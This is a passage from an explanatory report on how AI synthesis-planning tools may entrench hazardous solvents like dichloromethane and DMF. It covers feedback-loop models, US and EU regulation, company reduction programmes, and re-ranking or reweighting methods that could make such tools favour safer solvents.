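If a developer retrains the tool each round on the latest reactions, p₀ becomes p, and the formula simplifies to p′ = 0.965p. The hazardous share then falls by 3.5% a round instead of 5%, and does not level off. This feedback loop weakens the lock-in here because the tool learns from chemists who have improved.

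This changes if the tool amplifies the more common choice. Suppose chemists can choose between only two solvents for a reaction, one hazardous and one safer, and the tool always suggests the more common one. As long as the hazardous solvent is more common, the tool suggests only that one, even if a developer retrains it every round. The table shows the hazardous solvent's share in each case.

| Round | No tool | Never retrained | Retrained each round | Retrained, always suggests the most common |
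|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 46% | 55% | 50% | 86% |
| 10 | 36% | 54% | 42% | 89% |
| 20 | 22% | 54% | 29% | 90% |

The last column is closest to what Arthur described, because a small difference at the start can decide the outcome. If the hazardous solvent starts at 51%, it reaches 89% after ten rounds. If it starts at 49%, the tool suggests the safer solvent, and the hazardous share falls to 1%. Once the share settles near 90%, the other chemists would have to cut it by about 43% a round, instead of 5%, to get it below half and change the tool's suggestion.

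Retraining is likely to take effect more slowly than in the model, because developers usually add new records to old ones. If 60% of 1.3 million past reactions used hazardous solvents, and chemists add 100,000 reactions of which only 30% do, the combined share is still about 58%. A tool trained on the whole collection would behave almost as it did before, at least for the first few rounds.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that chemists who do not use the tool copy the field as a whole, including the reactions that follow the tool. If they instead improved on their own previous choices, their hazardous share would fall towards zero. The total would then settle at the tool's own contribution of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18%, instead of 54%. Two thirds of the eventual lock-in in the model therefore comes from chemists copying other chemists, which makes the evidence on precedent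 especially important.

York's finding that the hazardous share has barely changed in four decades casts doubt on the 5% improvement. If that finding is right, d has been close to zero for most of that time, even without machine learning. With d = 0, a tool that repeats the 60% share leaves it at 60%, as it would have been without the tool. Such a tool can hold back an improvement that would otherwise have happened, but to raise the share it would have to amplify it by suggesting hazardous solvents more than 60% of the time.

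### Where the loop could break

Chemists do not have to accept a tool's suggestions. Tu and colleagues intend ASKCOS to assist experts, not replace them, and find it useful to check its proposals against the literature. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output. This should catch solvents that don't work, but a chemist who looks up whether dichloromethane works for an amide coupling will find plenty of papers in which it did. Checking helps only if chemists also check for hazard. In the model, if they replaced half of the hazardous suggestions with safer solvents, the hazardous share would settle at 27% instead of 54% with a tool that nobody retrains.

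Process chemists, who develop methods for making drugs in large quantities, may replace the solvent later. Their work starts at about 50 g, according to Genheden's slides. Changing the solvent at that stage can prevent far more pollution than changing it in a research laboratory. However, the original reaction can still enter the training data from the patent, so a later change reduces the harm but may not stop AI tools from suggesting the original solvent again.

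Some companies also train tools on their own experiments. AstraZeneca has done so with AiZynthFinder, but Saigiridharan and colleagues combined the company's notebooks with two commercial collections, Reaxys and Pistachio. If half of a condition recommender's records came from notebooks with a 30% hazardous share and half from patents with a 60% share, its training data would be 45% hazardous. In the model, a tool that repeated this share and was never updated would bring the total hazardous share down to about 40%.

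A company's notebooks can also reflect its own chemists' habits. Jia and colleagues examined 557 experiments that three students had carried out in their laboratory over three years. The students ran nearly all of them at pH 8, following a published precedent, although the random experiments later succeeded over a wide pH range.

Automated laboratories could produce data that do not depend on past choices. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, removing those that are impossible or impractical for reasons such as cost and safety, and choosing among the rest at random. A laboratory could remove hazardous solvents in the second step, or test them alongside safer ones to see whether they work better. The 370 random experiments beat a larger set of human choices, so such data may not need to be vast to be useful, at least for a narrow type of reaction.

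Covering the many reactions in patents would take far more experiments, and AI has so far helped least with physical work. Codreanu and colleagues found that experiments and validation are becoming the bottleneck as AI speeds up other research. Hall (2026) also reports this result in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Automation does not guarantee safer solvents either. A model trained on Molecule.one's new coupling would have one more example of a reaction in hazardous solvents.

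## What has changed chemists' solvent choices so far

The fourth premise of York's argument is that no other force corrects the pattern. Laws and company programmes have cut the use of some solvents in some places without help from AI, although hazardous solvents' overall share of patented reactions has stayed roughly the same for four decades. Whether these measures could offset the influence of synthesis tools depends on why chemists keep using hazardous solvents and which chemists the measures reach.

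### Why hazardous solvents persist

Dichloromethane has other advantages besides its low boiling point and its ability to dissolve most organic compounds. Sherwood (2025), in *How do you (dis)solve a problem like methylene chloride?*, compares it with ethyl acetate, a common alternative for extractions. Dichloromethane takes up only about a tenth as much water, so the solvent and water layers stay purer and are less likely to form an emulsion, a cloudy mixture that separates slowly. It is also denser than water, so it sinks to the bottom and the chemist can drain it off first, which helps most with large volumes. Unlike ethyl acetate, it is not flammable, so a factory that switches to ethyl acetate has to revise its fire precautions.

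Jordan, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Replacement of Less-Preferred Dipolar Aprotic and Ethereal Solvents in Synthetic Organic Chemistry*, explain that solvents like DMF also dissolve a wide variety of materials, often including salts. They speed up nucleophilic substitution, in which an electron-rich reactant, the nucleophile, displaces part of another molecule. Water or methanol would make the nucleophile less reactive by forming hydrogen bonds with it, but DMF does not. DMF is also cheap, at as little as £10 a litre in bulk.

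To replace either solvent, a chemist has to test the reaction again, and the same testing avoids far more solvent use at large scale. Suppose that testing a few alternatives takes a day. For a medicinal chemist who will run the reaction once, in 20 ml of dichloromethane, finding an alternative that works saves 20 ml. For a factory that runs the same reaction 50 times a year in 1,000 litres, it saves 50,000 litres a year.

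Chemists can save time by following a published procedure. Jordan, Hall and colleagues list the large literature on DMF and similar solvents as one of the main reasons these solvents are popular. In an opinion article, *Modernizing the 12 principles of green chemistry* (2026), Lipshutz and Handa argue that chemists choosing reagents "go with what they know, or what has worked previously", and that cost is only occasionally decisive. They suspect that contract research and manufacturing firms are an exception and look mainly at immediate costs. Habit and cost are hard to separate, because following precedent is also the cheapest way to get a reaction that works.

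### The US rule on dichloromethane

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the strongest attempt to restrict dichloromethane, which it calls methylene chloride. The solvent's vapour can kill quickly. Sherwood cites 85 deaths in the United States since 1980, 74 of them at work, with paint stripping in enclosed spaces as the main cause.

In May 2024 the EPA finalised a rule on methylene chloride under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. The rule prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). It set an exposure limit of 2 ppm averaged over an eight-hour working day, compared with the existing workplace limit of 25 ppm, and a short-term limit of 16 ppm, compared with 125 ppm before.

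The permitted uses included laboratory research. Employers would have to monitor the air, keep exposure below the new limits, and provide training and protective equipment. The pharmaceutical industry, which Sherwood says accounts for about a third of dichloromethane use, was exempt because other legislation covers it. Many of the reactions in patents come from this industry, which the rule would not have restricted even in full force.

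Laboratories outside the exemption had trouble with the rule. Mondaq's *EPA Will Publish Final Rule Extending Compliance Dates for Laboratories* describes organisations that used small quantities, somewhat infrequently, in what could be hundreds of separate laboratories. In November 2025, EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025) extended the May and August 2025 deadlines, which had already passed, by 18 months for non-federal laboratories. AIHA's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines for Methylene Chloride Final Rule* (2025) lists the new deadlines, which run from 9 November 2026 for air monitoring into February 2027.

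On 15 September 2026, before either date, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule. It ruled for the companies that had challenged the rule and rejected a separate challenge from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, and sent the matter back to the EPA. The agency had already told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

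The judges objected to how the EPA had justified its restrictions. Jones explains that the agency had assessed the risk of the chemical as a whole, while the court read the law as requiring a separate assessment for each use. The court also found no support for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. The ruling does not mean that dichloromethane is safe, and the EPA can still write a new rule. But the decision may make later rules harder to write. In *The East Fork Decision* (2026), Bergeson expects it to have far-reaching effects on how the agency regulates other chemicals, because the court demanded a stronger record of evidence.

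The bans and the 2 ppm limit therefore no longer apply, and the workplace limit is again the older 25 ppm. In mid-November 2026 Jones could not identify the EPA's next formal step. Companies that had already replaced dichloromethane to comply may well stay with the new solvent, since switching back would also cost money. Those that had waited now have one less reason to replace it.

### What the emissions data show

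US factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. Sherwood found that they released more than a million litres of dichloromethane each year from 2020 to 2022, and about 800,000 litres in 2023. Chemical manufacturing was the largest source, and nearly all of the solvent went into the air. Sherwood suggests that the drop in 2023 could be the start of a concerted effort to use less dichloromethane.

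Four years of data with one low value at the end are too few to show a trend. A single large plant could account for much of the fall by closing, cutting production or installing better vapour-capture equipment. The fall came before the EPA finalised its rule, so the rule cannot have required it, though some companies may have been preparing. Several more years of data would help, especially now that the rule is gone.

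Emissions also differ from use, since a factory that captures more of its vapour may still buy as much dichloromethane as before. The trend in emissions may be different elsewhere, as Sherwood cites measurements showing that they have risen worldwide.

### European limits on DMF and NMP

The European Union has restricted DMF and N-methyl-2-pyrrolidone (NMP), which has similar uses and is also toxic to reproduction. Jordan, Hall and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2022. Since May 2020, suppliers have been able to sell NMP at concentrations above 0.3% only if they provide safety documents and set suitable conditions for the workers who use it. The DMF restriction has the same concentration threshold and a start date of 12 December 2023. Its safety documents must include worker exposure limits of 6 mg per cubic metre of air (about 2 ppm) and 1.1 mg per kilogram of body weight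 per day through the skin.

These restrictions make DMF and NMP safer to use but do not ban them. A chemist with a good fume hood can keep running reactions in DMF, and the reaction records will look the same as before. Such limits could therefore prevent much harm without changing the York study's percentage.

The rules for 1,2-dichloroethane put more pressure on solvent choice. Industrial users in the EU need authorisation, which lasts four to 12 years depending on the case. Jordan, Hall and colleagues explain that the permits are short because regulators want companies to find an alternative before their permits expire.

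Regulation can also keep an old solvent in place. Food law tends to list permitted solvents rather than banned ones, so a company with a new, safer solvent may have to wait for the law to change before using it. Sherwood points out that the United States and the EU both allow dichloromethane for decaffeinating coffee, provided the residue is below 10 ppm and 2 ppm respectively.

### When the replacement is no better

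A restriction helps only if chemists switch to something safer. Regrettable substitution means replacing a restricted chemical with another that proves similarly harmful, and dichloromethane's history is nearly an example.

Early solvent guides presented dichloromethane as safer than chloroform or 1,2-dichloroethane. Sherwood considers this understandable. Chloroform carries a warning about organ damage from repeated exposure and 1,2-dichloroethane is an established carcinogen, while dichloromethane is only a suspected one. But dichloromethane depletes the ozone layer, which its hazard statements do not mention, and its vapour has caused the deaths described above. Sherwood concludes that it poses greater risks than those statements suggest.

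A chemist who followed the guides' advice to replace chloroform with dichloromethane moved from CHEM21's highly hazardous class to its hazardous class. The switch doesn't change the total in a study that counts both classes as hazardous. It was probably still an improvement for people in the laboratory, because chloroform has much stricter exposure limits. The substitution was regrettable mainly because dichloromethane is another solvent that chemists now need to replace.

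Sherwood searched SciFinder, a database of the chemical literature, for the solvents chemists used in common reactions between January 2020 and March 2025. The table shows four of these reactions, with some of the safer options that Sherwood collected from published research.

| Reaction | Share in dichloromethane | Other common solvents | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amide coupling with the reagent HATU | 18% | DMF (74%) | Ethyl acetate, with a different reagent |
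| Removing a Boc group, which protects an amine, with trifluoroacetic acid | 44% | 1,4-Dioxane (23%) | Water or acetonitrile, with heat instead of the acid |
| Joining an amine to an aldehyde (reductive amination) with the reagent STAB | 42% | 1,2-Dichloroethane (25%) | Ethyl acetate or dimethyl carbonate |
| Making a sulphonamide from an amine and a sulphonyl chloride | About 67% | THF and DMF | Water, with controlled acidity |

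Almost a quarter of the reactions in dichloromethane that Sherwood found are amide formations. Because most amide couplings already use something else, Sherwood suggests that chemists could easily avoid dichloromethane by following another common procedure. But the most common procedure with the coupling reagent HATU uses DMF, which has a worse health score in CHEM21 than dichloromethane. The alternatives for the other reactions are also hazardous. 1,4-Dioxane and 1,2-dichloroethane cause cancer, and THF is suspected of causing it. A chemist who simply switched to the next most popular solvent would often make a regrettable substitution.

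The safer options take varying amounts of extra work. Reductive amination is the simplest case, since researchers have shown that ethyl acetate and dimethyl carbonate work well with a wide range of starting materials. For the amide coupling, the chemist has to change the reagent as well as the solvent. Cyrene, a solvent made from plant material, works with HATU, but it mixes with water and takes a lot of washing to remove from the product.

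New solvents are also risky because they may not have been studied enough. Jordan, Hall and colleagues mention diformylxylose, which researchers proposed as a replacement for DMF and related solvents before anyone had tested its toxicity. Sulfolane, which lost its recommended status, is an earlier example.

### A department that halved its use

Company programmes can work faster than regulation. Dutta, McGranaghan and colleagues (2022), in *A case study in green chemistry*, report that an industrial research and development department of about 300 chemists halved its use of seven hazardous solvents in two years. The department was working towards a target it had set as part of a commitment to more sustainable chemistry. Dutta and colleagues describe the change as partly one of mindset, which fits the evidence that habit helps to keep these solvents in use.

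Halving in two years is a cut of about 29% a year. That is fast compared with the York study's finding of little change over four decades, but the two figures may measure different things. A company that wants to use less solvent will look at quantities, and most of the solvent in an experiment often goes into purification, which patent records tend to leave out.

Suppose a chemist uses 20 ml of dichloromethane for a reaction, 80 ml to extract the product and 400 ml to purify it by chromatography. Replacing only the chromatography solvent cuts dichloromethane use from 500 ml to 100 ml, or by 80%, but the reaction record still lists dichloromethane. Chemists have good replacements for this step. Sherwood reproduces a chart that matches mixtures of dichloromethane and methanol with alternatives of similar strength. Heptane with varying amounts of a 3:1 blend of ethyl acetate and ethanol is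 broadly useful, although all three solvents are flammable. A department could therefore greatly reduce its dichloromethane use while synthesis tools trained on its patents still learned to suggest the solvent.

It is also unclear how much of the halving was due to the programme. The chemists may have run fewer reactions in the second year, or switched to solvents outside the seven. If the figure is a combined total, use of one solvent could have fallen sharply while use of the rest barely changed. A similar department without a programme would have been a useful comparison. The researchers were also reporting on their own department, and companies whose programmes failed have less reason to publish. Still, a reduction this large among 300 chemists is hard to explain by chance, and it shows that an employer can change solvent use in a research department within a few years.

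Pfizer has kept up a change for longer. In their review of chlorinated solvents, Jordan and colleagues report that by 2015 the company had gone at least eight years without transferring a process that used a halogenated solvent to manufacturing. That is a stricter test than using fewer litres of solvent, but it applies at the end of development. Chemists may have used dichloromethane in several years of research on a compound before then.

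### Whether these forces reach early research

Taken literally, premise 4 is false, because other forces have already changed how much of some solvents chemists use. York's warning depends only on a weaker and much more plausible version, that those forces don't affect the laboratories whose reactions make up the patent record.

Regulation has had little direct effect on drug research. The US rule exempted the pharmaceutical industry even before the court struck it down, and the EU's restrictions on DMF and NMP mainly control exposure. Sherwood finds that use of dichloromethane "has not wavered" in research laboratories shielded from most regulation. Papers in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* average 12 reactions in dichloromethane each.

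Scale also seems to affect which solvent chemists choose. According to Jordan, Hall and colleagues, acetonitrile was the most common solvent of its type in the process chemistry journal *Organic Process Research & Development* in 2020, while DMF was the most common in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. They suggest that chemists preparing for large-scale production assess risks in more depth, which may rule out DMF. Someone making a few milligrams of a compound that will probably fail has less reason to assess the risks that closely.

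Solvent choices can change in early research, though. Pfizer cut its chloroform use by 98% in its drug discovery laboratories, and the 300 chemists also worked in research and development. In both cases the employer drove the change, so it reached only its own chemists. University groups and contract research firms would need a similar push from someone else, such as a funder, a journal or a client.

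The feedback-loop model in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If nobody retrains the tool, the hazardous share settles at 54% when other chemists cut it by 5% a round. If one round is a year and all the other chemists cut the share by 29% a round, as fast as the department reduced its use, it settles at 36%. If only one in ten of them does so and the rest change nothing, the average cut is 2.9% and the share settles at 56%, slightly below its starting value of 60%.

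## Making synthesis tools favour safer solvents

The University of York predicts that synthesis tools will favour hazardous solvents "without deliberate intervention". A developer could intervene in the training data, the training objective, the ranking of suggestions, or the screen the chemist sees.

These can be compared using an invented reaction for which 50% of the records use dichloromethane, 25% DMF, 20% ethyl acetate and 5% 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. A model trained on these records gives each solvent a probability equal to its share of them, so with no intervention it suggests dichloromethane first.

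### Changing what the tool learns

The crudest method is to delete every record with a hazardous solvent. In the example, this leaves only ethyl acetate and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. But if chemists have always run some other type of reaction in DMF, filtering removes every example of it. If 60% of 1.3 million reactions used a hazardous solvent, filtering would also leave only 520,000 and discard useful information about catalysts and temperatures from the rest. A developer could keep that information by deleting only the solvent from each record.

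Reweighting keeps every record but counts some more than others. If each of 20 ethyl acetate records counts three times, ethyl acetate has a weight of 60 against 50 for dichloromethane, and the tool suggests ethyl acetate first. Beker and colleagues gave extra weight to rare classes of solvent, which can favour a rare solvent that is hazardous. Basing the weights on a solvent selection guide avoids that problem.

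Neither method adds information about whether the reaction works in ethyl acetate. New experiments would, and patents are a poor substitute for them. Derbenev and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million patented reactions, only 53% of which reported a yield. In *A surprising ally in the fight to make chemistry greener* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Jonathan Hirst and Joe Heeley of the University of Nottingham describe the chemical literature as highly biased towards positive results. A laboratory that tried common reactions in safer solvents and recorded the failures would fill part of this gap. The developer would also have to change how the tool learns, because a condition recommender that treats every recorded solvent as a right answer would learn to suggest the ones that failed.

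A developer can also change the training objective by adding a hazard term to the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(s_i | R_i) + β(1/N) Σ_i Σ_s p(s | R_i) h_s

The first part is the usual loss, and the second is the average hazard of the model's suggestions. A solvent's hazard score, h_s, is 0 if it is recommended, 1 if problematic and 2 if hazardous, and β sets how much hazard matters. In the example, with β ≈ 0.40, the loss is lowest when dichloromethane and ethyl acetate each have a probability of 38%. With a larger β, ethyl acetate ranks first.

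The drawback is that the model's probabilities no longer reflect what chemists did. A low probability could mean that chemists rarely use a solvent or that the developer penalised it. Changing β also requires retraining the model.

### Re-ranking the suggestions

Re-ranking leaves the trained model alone and changes only the order of its suggestions. Each solvent gets the score

score = ln p − λh

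where p is the model's probability, ln is the natural logarithm, h is the same hazard value as before, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solvent with the highest score comes first. The table gives the scores for the example.

| Solvent | p | h | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | 0.50 | 2 | −0.69 | −1.29 | −1.69 | −2.69 |
| DMF | 0.25 | 2 | −1.39 | −1.99 | −2.39 | −3.39 |
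| Ethyl acetate | 0.20 | 0 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran | 0.05 | 1 | −3.00 | −3.30 | −3.50 | −4.00 |

Ethyl acetate has no penalty, so its score stays the same while the others fall. At λ = 0.3 it has passed DMF, and at λ = 0.5 it has passed dichloromethane too. The exact point at which it overtakes dichloromethane comes from setting the two scores equal:

ln 0.50 − 2λ = ln 0.20

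λ = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.20) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.46

The penalty is equivalent to multiplying each probability by e^(−λh). At λ = 0.5, a recommended solvent therefore ranks above a hazardous one unless the hazardous one is more than 2.7 times as probable. At λ = 1 the factor is 7.4, so a recommended solvent with a probability of 7% would rank above dichloromethane at 50%. Choosing λ means judging how far to depart from common practice for the sake of a safer solvent. Changing λ takes no retraining, so a developer could let users set it with a slider.

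Reweighting the records by the same factor, e^(−λh), would make a perfectly fitted model rank the solvents in the same order as re-ranking does. But re-ranking also keeps the original probabilities, so the tool can show the chemist that ethyl acetate is first because it is safer and that dichloromethane is more common.

### Re-ranking whole routes

A route planner can apply a similar penalty to every step of a synthesis. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Nowak, Woźniakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 Wang, Qian and colleagues added green solvent recommendations to a planner that learned from its own searches, and found shorter and potentially greener routes.

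*From Feasible to Practical* (Hastedt, Zhang and del Rio Chanona, 2026) describes a more recent planner. A retrosynthesis model proposes each reaction, and QUARC, the condition recommender trained on patents, proposes two likely sets of conditions for it. The planner gives the solvents and catalysts a toxicity penalty between 0 and 1, using CHEM21 for the solvents. It also gives the reaction a penalty of −ln P ÷ 10, where P is the probability the retrosynthesis model assigns to it. Minimising a weighted sum of the two penalties is the same as maximising ln P minus a multiple of the toxicity penalty. This is the re-ranking formula with the probability of a reaction in place of the probability of a solvent.

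That difference matters when the two most likely sets of conditions both use hazardous solvents. For the invented reaction, those solvents would be dichloromethane and DMF, so the planner would never evaluate ethyl acetate. It could avoid the hazard only by selecting a different reaction.

The planner also takes into account temperature, wasted atoms and how easily the chemist can separate the product. It tries many combinations of weights for the criteria and returns a set of routes, none of which can be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Hastedt and colleagues tested it on 190 molecules from US patents with three retrosynthesis models. The table shows the share of molecules for which each method found at least one route.

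| Retrosynthesis model | Ordinary search | Varying weights | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Edits | 100% | 97.9% | 90.5% |
| PDVN | 98.9% | 96.8% | 69.8% |
| NeuralSym | 61.6% | 60.0% | 47.4% |

Varying the weights reduced the share of molecules for which the planner found a route by only about two percentage points, while fixed weights reduced it by between 9.5 and 29.1 points. A planner with a constant penalty could therefore fail to find any route to some molecules, and a chemist who gets no answer will probably turn to another tool.

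The new planner's sets of routes were 5–8% better on a measure that combines all three practical criteria, so the result does not show how much the solvent hazard fell. The study was also purely computational. Published sources supplied toxicity scores for only about 150 of QUARC's 1,375 possible agents, and the language model GPT-4o scored the rest.

Nowak and colleagues give a reason to check such scores. They had ChatGPT calculate the hazard of textbook syntheses from a published method and safety data. It needed five to eight prompts to reach the right total for each of the first five syntheses. With better prompts, it got five of the next eight right without correction. The chatbot had sometimes left chemicals out, or used another chemical's data when a value was missing, without notifying the user. Scoring one solvent is simpler than scoring a whole procedure, and newer models may do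 better, but an error in a solvent's score would affect every route that uses that solvent.

### When the safer solvent does not work

The re-ranking score does not directly measure whether the reaction works in ethyl acetate. The probability is a weak clue, because chemists mostly report reactions that succeeded. But a solvent can also have a low probability because few chemists have tried it.

Two sets of experiments show why this matters. *Interactive Knowledge-Based Kernel PCA for Solvent Selection* (Boobier, Heeley and colleagues, 2025) takes them from earlier studies, one of which Sneddon co-wrote. One reaction makes a thioester, a sulphur-containing relative of an ester, and the other joins benzaldehyde to aniline by reductive amination. The table shows how much of the starting material reacted.

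| Solvent | Class | Thioester | Reductive amination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | Hazardous | High | 100% |
| DMF | Hazardous | Highest | Below 40% |
| Ethyl acetate | Recommended | About 40% | 80–90% |
| 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran | Problematic | About 40% | Below 40% |

A tool that started with the probabilities in the example and re-ranked them at λ = 0.5 would suggest ethyl acetate for both reactions. This is reasonable for the amination, but for the thioester it would waste more than half of the starting material unless the chemist could improve the yield with more time or heat.

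Safer solvents worked well in both cases. Acetonitrile, classed as problematic rather than hazardous, was in the high-yielding group for the thioester, and isopropanol, classed as recommended, gave 100% in the amination. A tool that could predict the outcome in each solvent could rule out the poor performers and suggest the safest of the rest.

Some of the necessary models exist. Chung and Green (2024), in *Machine learning from quantum chemistry to predict experimental solvent effects*, trained one on calculations for more than 28,000 reactions and 295 solvents. It predicts how much a change of solvent speeds up or slows down a reaction, and against experimental data its relative rates were reliable to within a factor of 4. If the model predicts that a reaction will take four hours in ethyl acetate, the real time could be from one to 16 hours. That is good enough to rule out a solvent in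 which the reaction would take weeks, but not to choose between two with similar predicted rates. The model covers neutral and free-radical reactions, so it leaves out many of the reactions of charged nucleophiles for which chemists value DMF. A predicted rate also does not show whether the reaction will form other products.

The ASKCOS suite offers a rougher check. Tu and colleagues describe a button that sends recommended conditions to a second model, which predicts the products. A chemist could replace the solvent in that model's input and see whether the expected product still ranks first. The developers advise reading the probabilities only qualitatively, so a small change in them would mean little.

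### Predicting which solvents could replace others

Re-ranking can only choose among solvents that the model can already predict and that a guide has scored. Substitution models are meant to widen that choice. *Machine Learning for Green Solvents* (Datta, Nistane and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the GSK guide, which gives each of 154 solvents a composite score from 1 to 10, where higher is better, unlike in CHEM21. The model predicts a solvent's score from its molecular structure. When the team left out each solvent in turn and predicted its score from the other 153, the average error was 0.65 points. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 language model did slightly worse.

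Datta and colleagues then predicted scores for 10,189 solvents and looked for replacements for 29 hazardous ones. A replacement needed a higher score and similar behaviour in dissolving things, which they measured with the Hansen distance:

R² = 4(D₁ − D₂)² + (P₁ − P₂)² + (H₁ − H₂)²

D, P and H describe the attraction between molecules due to dispersion forces, polarity and hydrogen bonds, and 1 and 2 stand for the two solvents. The team accepted a replacement if R was below 4. For dichloromethane and ethyl acetate, R is about 3.1, and the scores are 4.8 and 7.0. The gap of 2.2 points is more than three times the average error, so there are good grounds for the model to rank ethyl acetate higher.

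Other suggestions rest on much smaller differences in score. Cyclopentyl methyl ether scores 5.12 and THF 4.98, a difference well within the error. The model also scored hexane slightly above heptane, although heptane is greener. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be frequent, because many candidates score only slightly higher than the solvent they would replace. One suggested substitute for benzene, cyclohexylbenzene, is reportedly toxic to aquatic life.

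They checked the method by comparing its suggestions with replacements already in the literature. It reproduced known swaps such as toluene for benzene and heptane for pentane. It also suggested dichloromethane for 1,2-dichloroethane, which they count as a success because the literature recommends the same change. Dichloromethane has a better GSK score, but it is still hazardous. Agreement with past advice is also a weak test of new suggestions, and the team did not try its new candidates in reactions.

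A substitute with similar solubility can still perform poorly. Ethyl acetate passes the Hansen test as a replacement for dichloromethane, but gave only about 40% in the thioester example. The test is more useful when the solvent only has to dissolve something, as in cleaning or coating. *A green solvent screening tool for emerging materials* (2026) also uses solubility as its main measure of performance, and reports how uncertain its comparisons are. But it applies only "very rudimentary filters" for hazard, and warns of errors in its hazard symbols because it collected them automatically from PubChem, a public database.

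Nowak and colleagues describe Allchemy, a route planner that some of them helped to develop. Its scoring favours greener solvents and avoids toxic intermediates and energy-intensive steps. They used it to design routes from industrial waste to essential medicines, and chemists carried out several of these in the laboratory and some at roughly kilogram scale. This shows that a planner can take greenness into account and still produce workable routes. It does not show how much the solvent preference contributed, because the scoring also takes other factors into account. To measure that, chemists would have to compare these routes with ones that the same planner designed without the preference.

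### Changing what the chemist sees

A developer can also leave the suggestions unchanged and show the hazard beside them. AI4Green, an electronic laboratory notebook from the University of Nottingham, does this when a chemist enters a reaction. If the chosen solvent is similar to a more sustainable one, it displays an alert and a link to a map of alternatives.

The map contains 57 solvents, coloured by CHEM21 class. Software places them according to 16 properties, such as boiling point and polarity, so that similar solvents are close together. A chemist can drag a solvent to a new position, and the software moves the others to fit. A chemist who has tried a reaction in a few solvents can group the successful ones, move the failures away, and look for safer solvents near the successes.

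Boobier and colleagues tried this with the thioester results. They moved dichloromethane and acetonitrile together on the map, but DMF, the best solvent, did not appear near them until they also moved ethyl acetate away. The map could therefore be used to find the best solvent from three results, but this was not a blind test, because they already knew where DMF should be and added the third solvent after the first attempt failed. The safer solvents near the successful ones were water, ethylene glycol, γ-valerolactone and dimethylethylene urea. None of these had been in the comparison, and they call for experiments to validate such suggestions.

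The map always places THF and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran close together because their properties are similar, but the two solvents can give very different yields. An alert based on the map could therefore recommend a poor substitute with no sign of a problem.

Alerts have an advantage over re-ranking because they leave the choice to the chemist, who may know why ethyl acetate would fail. But they are easy to ignore. Hirst and Heeley argue that tools have to be part of the software chemists use to plan experiments, because busy researchers rarely get round to finding and testing greener options. Blackshaw, Davies and colleagues report in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Tree Search for Retrosynthesis* (2025) that AI4Green now includes route planning, so chemists can use the same notebook to plan a synthesis and check its solvents. Its reach depends on how many chemists use electronic notebooks, and in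 2022 Derbenev and colleagues reported that most still preferred paper.

### How AI could help green chemistry

Nowak and colleagues accept that chemists tend to repeat popular conditions, but they argue that AI could counter the habit, which is nearly the opposite of the York study's conclusion. A planner often finds dozens of routes to the same molecule with similar costs and difficulty, so choosing the greenest adds little expense. Software can also check the hazard of every solvent in every route, which few chemists would have time to do.

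The feedback-loop model described earlier supports this in theory. In that model, if 60% of the suggestions from a tool that is never retrained are hazardous, the overall hazardous share stays at 54%. If re-ranking lowers the tool's figure to 20%, the overall share settles at 18%. Even if the other chemists made no improvement of their own, the share would gradually fall to 20%, because they copy a field to which the tool keeps adding safer examples. The mechanism that York warns about would then favour safer solvents.

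This result assumes that chemists accept the safer suggestions as readily as the old ones. If ethyl acetate fails a few times, they may stop following the tool or set λ to zero.

### Objections to intervening

Re-ranking can do little for solvents with hardly any records, and recommended solvents make up only a small share of York's data. If a recommended solvent has a probability of 0.5% and dichloromethane 50%, λ has to exceed 2.3 to reverse their order, and a penalty that strong would also promote solvents that chemists avoid for good reason. If the solvent is missing from the model's list, as it would be in QUARC if it occurred fewer than 50 times, no value of λ can promote it. These limits are a good argument for new experiments, especially on the most common reactions, where each result would be useful to many chemists, but a weaker argument against re-ranking ethyl acetate, which already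 has plenty of records.

Another worry is that a safer solvent could lower the yield. A medicinal chemist with only a few milligrams of a rare intermediate may reasonably choose dichloromethane rather than risk losing half of it. A tool can allow for this by showing both solvents, or by re-ranking solvents only for reaction types in which the safer one has a good record, such as reductive amination in ethyl acetate.

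A lower yield can also create more waste, and even increase the use of the solvent the chemist wanted to avoid. Suppose the last step of a synthesis gives a 90% yield in dichloromethane and 40% in ethyl acetate. Each batch needs 1 litre of solvent for this step, plus 2 litres of dichloromethane to make its starting materials. To get the same amount of product with ethyl acetate, the chemist has to run 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 batches. Dichloromethane use rises from 3 litres to 4.5, and the chemist also uses 2.25 litres of ethyl acetate. The change saves dichloromethane only if the yield in ethyl acetate is above 60%. A reaction record would still list the last step under a recommended solvent, so the recorded share of hazardous solvents would fall even though more dichloromethane was used. Judging the whole route by the total amount of each solvent would fix this, but that is harder for a tool because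 reaction records usually leave out purification.

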